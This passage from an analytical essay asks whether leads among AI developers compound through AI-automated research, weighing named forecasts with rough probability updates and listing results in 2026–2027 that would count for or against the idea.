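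Suppose the pitch meant that a single company would pull away from all the others. The chance that three companies would still be trading first place in late 2026 was then perhaps 10% if the forecast was right and 60% if it was wrong. Someone who had given the forecast a 30% chance should now give it about 7%.

The record is less damaging to the forecast if it meant that a small group would shut out everyone else. Moonshot came second on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had made nearly all the best models of the previous two years. The probability of an outsider placing that high was perhaps 25% if the forecast was right and 40% if it was wrong, so a 30% chance that the forecast is right falls only to 21%. Moonshot was also further behind on other tests.

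The group version could also come true without increasing returns. Amodei told Patel that he expected "three, maybe four" companies to remain, rather than a monopoly, because a newcomer would need enormous capital and expertise, as in cloud computing. High entry costs can protect a group of leaders for years while they continue to overtake one another.

### Whether "too early" can excuse anything

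An obvious objection to the idea that increasing returns arrive late is that it fits any result, since widening gaps would mean the feedback has started and unchanged gaps would mean it has not started yet. A theory that fits both results equally well gains no support from either. Amodei's answer to Patel is open to this objection, because he said that everything so far was "consistent with" a snowball that had only begun to roll, and he also mentioned leakage to rivals.

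Proponents of increasing returns can reply that they stated the condition for a decisive lead before they needed it to explain convergence. Aschenbrenner had tied such a lead to automated research by June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in his *Situational Awareness* series, made China's chances depend on American developers' security. In January 2025, just after R1 had made leads look short-lived, Amodei wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

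Some people who believe AI leads compound have also published where their forecasts missed. In a reply to criticism from MIRI, an *AI 2027* co-author wrote that the race had turned out closer than expected and counted this against that part of the scenario, but still thought a lead of a couple of months would probably return. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the people who graded the scenario's predictions reported that AI progress up to February 2026 had been 17% slower than forecast, while revenue was ahead.

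The theory's holders have lately moved their forecast dates earlier, whereas they would be expected to keep postponing them if they were only making excuses. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. The group shortened its forecasts again in November. Earlier dates make the theory easier to refute, because "too early to tell" stops being a good answer sooner.

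FutureSearch, whose forecasters had helped write the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, made a more specific prediction. It said that the company with the best feedback loop in AI research would lead at the end of 2026, and it picked Anthropic. Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index in November. But FutureSearch had already ranked Anthropic's models first when it made the prediction, so a forecaster who expected no change would have picked the same winner.

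Supporters of increasing returns can explain the convergence by saying that AI was doing too little research for leads to compound. This explanation has limits, because the amount of research AI does can be measured independently of the gaps between developers. It works well for 2023 and 2024, when AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's code, but it is much weaker for late 2026 and will be unavailable for 2027 if METR is right about the speed-up. Supporters can still say that the decisive stage lies ahead. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the gains came mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

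Several results would now count against late returns, or at least against the claim that they make a lead compound:

- If AI keeps making Anthropic 1.7 times as fast and Google does not speed up, Anthropic should gain about 10 ECI points on Google in a year. If outside testers confirm both speeds but the two companies are still level in the summer of 2027, something is wrong with the theory or with the measurements.
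- If both companies have sped up and are still level, returns are increasing but the lead is not compounding.
- If a company comes to rely on AI alone for its research and rivals still match it a year later, the claim Amadori and colleagues describe, that any gap at that stage can only grow, is false.

A forecast by scaling01 can be tested sooner. It predicted that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 around 23 December 2026, with a 90% interval from early November 2026 to late February 2027. A much later match would suggest that the lag was lengthening, but it would be poor evidence of compounding because the new limits on Chinese companies' access to chips could cause the same delay.

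A year of steady gaps between the leading American developers would be more informative than a widening gap. If the chance of the gaps staying steady throughout 2027 were 20% under late returns and 70% under no returns, a steady 2027 would favour no returns by 3.5 to 1. That is more than twice the ratio from the whole record since 2023.

### Whether the old conditions will last

People who expect convergence to continue are also assuming that leaders will keep publishing, selling access to their best models and losing staff to rivals. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that benchmark leads "confer no durable advantage", which is a fair description of a period when all three were happening.

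Second Thoughts notes that leading American developers now rarely publish their advances, but that alone has not stopped followers. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, yet six other companies had reasoning models within nine months. Nobody has tested what happens when leaders withhold the models themselves for a long time. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got a comparable model, a gap too short to show much.

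Followers have also changed their methods when they needed to. Interconnects reports that a few leading American developers pay huge sums for new training environments and datasets, and that fast followers, many of them Chinese, buy the same products later at a steep discount. Ending distillation would not stop this trade. Theft would also remain possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the highest level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

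Leaders have a strong financial reason to keep selling. Amodei told Patel that a company which used all its compute for training and served no customers could not raise money or buy more compute the next year. Earlier in the interview, Patel had argued that a developer should put more than half of its compute into research if that would speed up AI progress. What leaders decide will affect the gaps a good deal. Suppose gaps have a 70% chance of staying steady if leaders sell their best models, but only 30% if they mostly keep them for their own use. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that leaders will keep them should put the overall chance of steady gaps at 54%, rather than the 70% they would get by extending the record since 2023.
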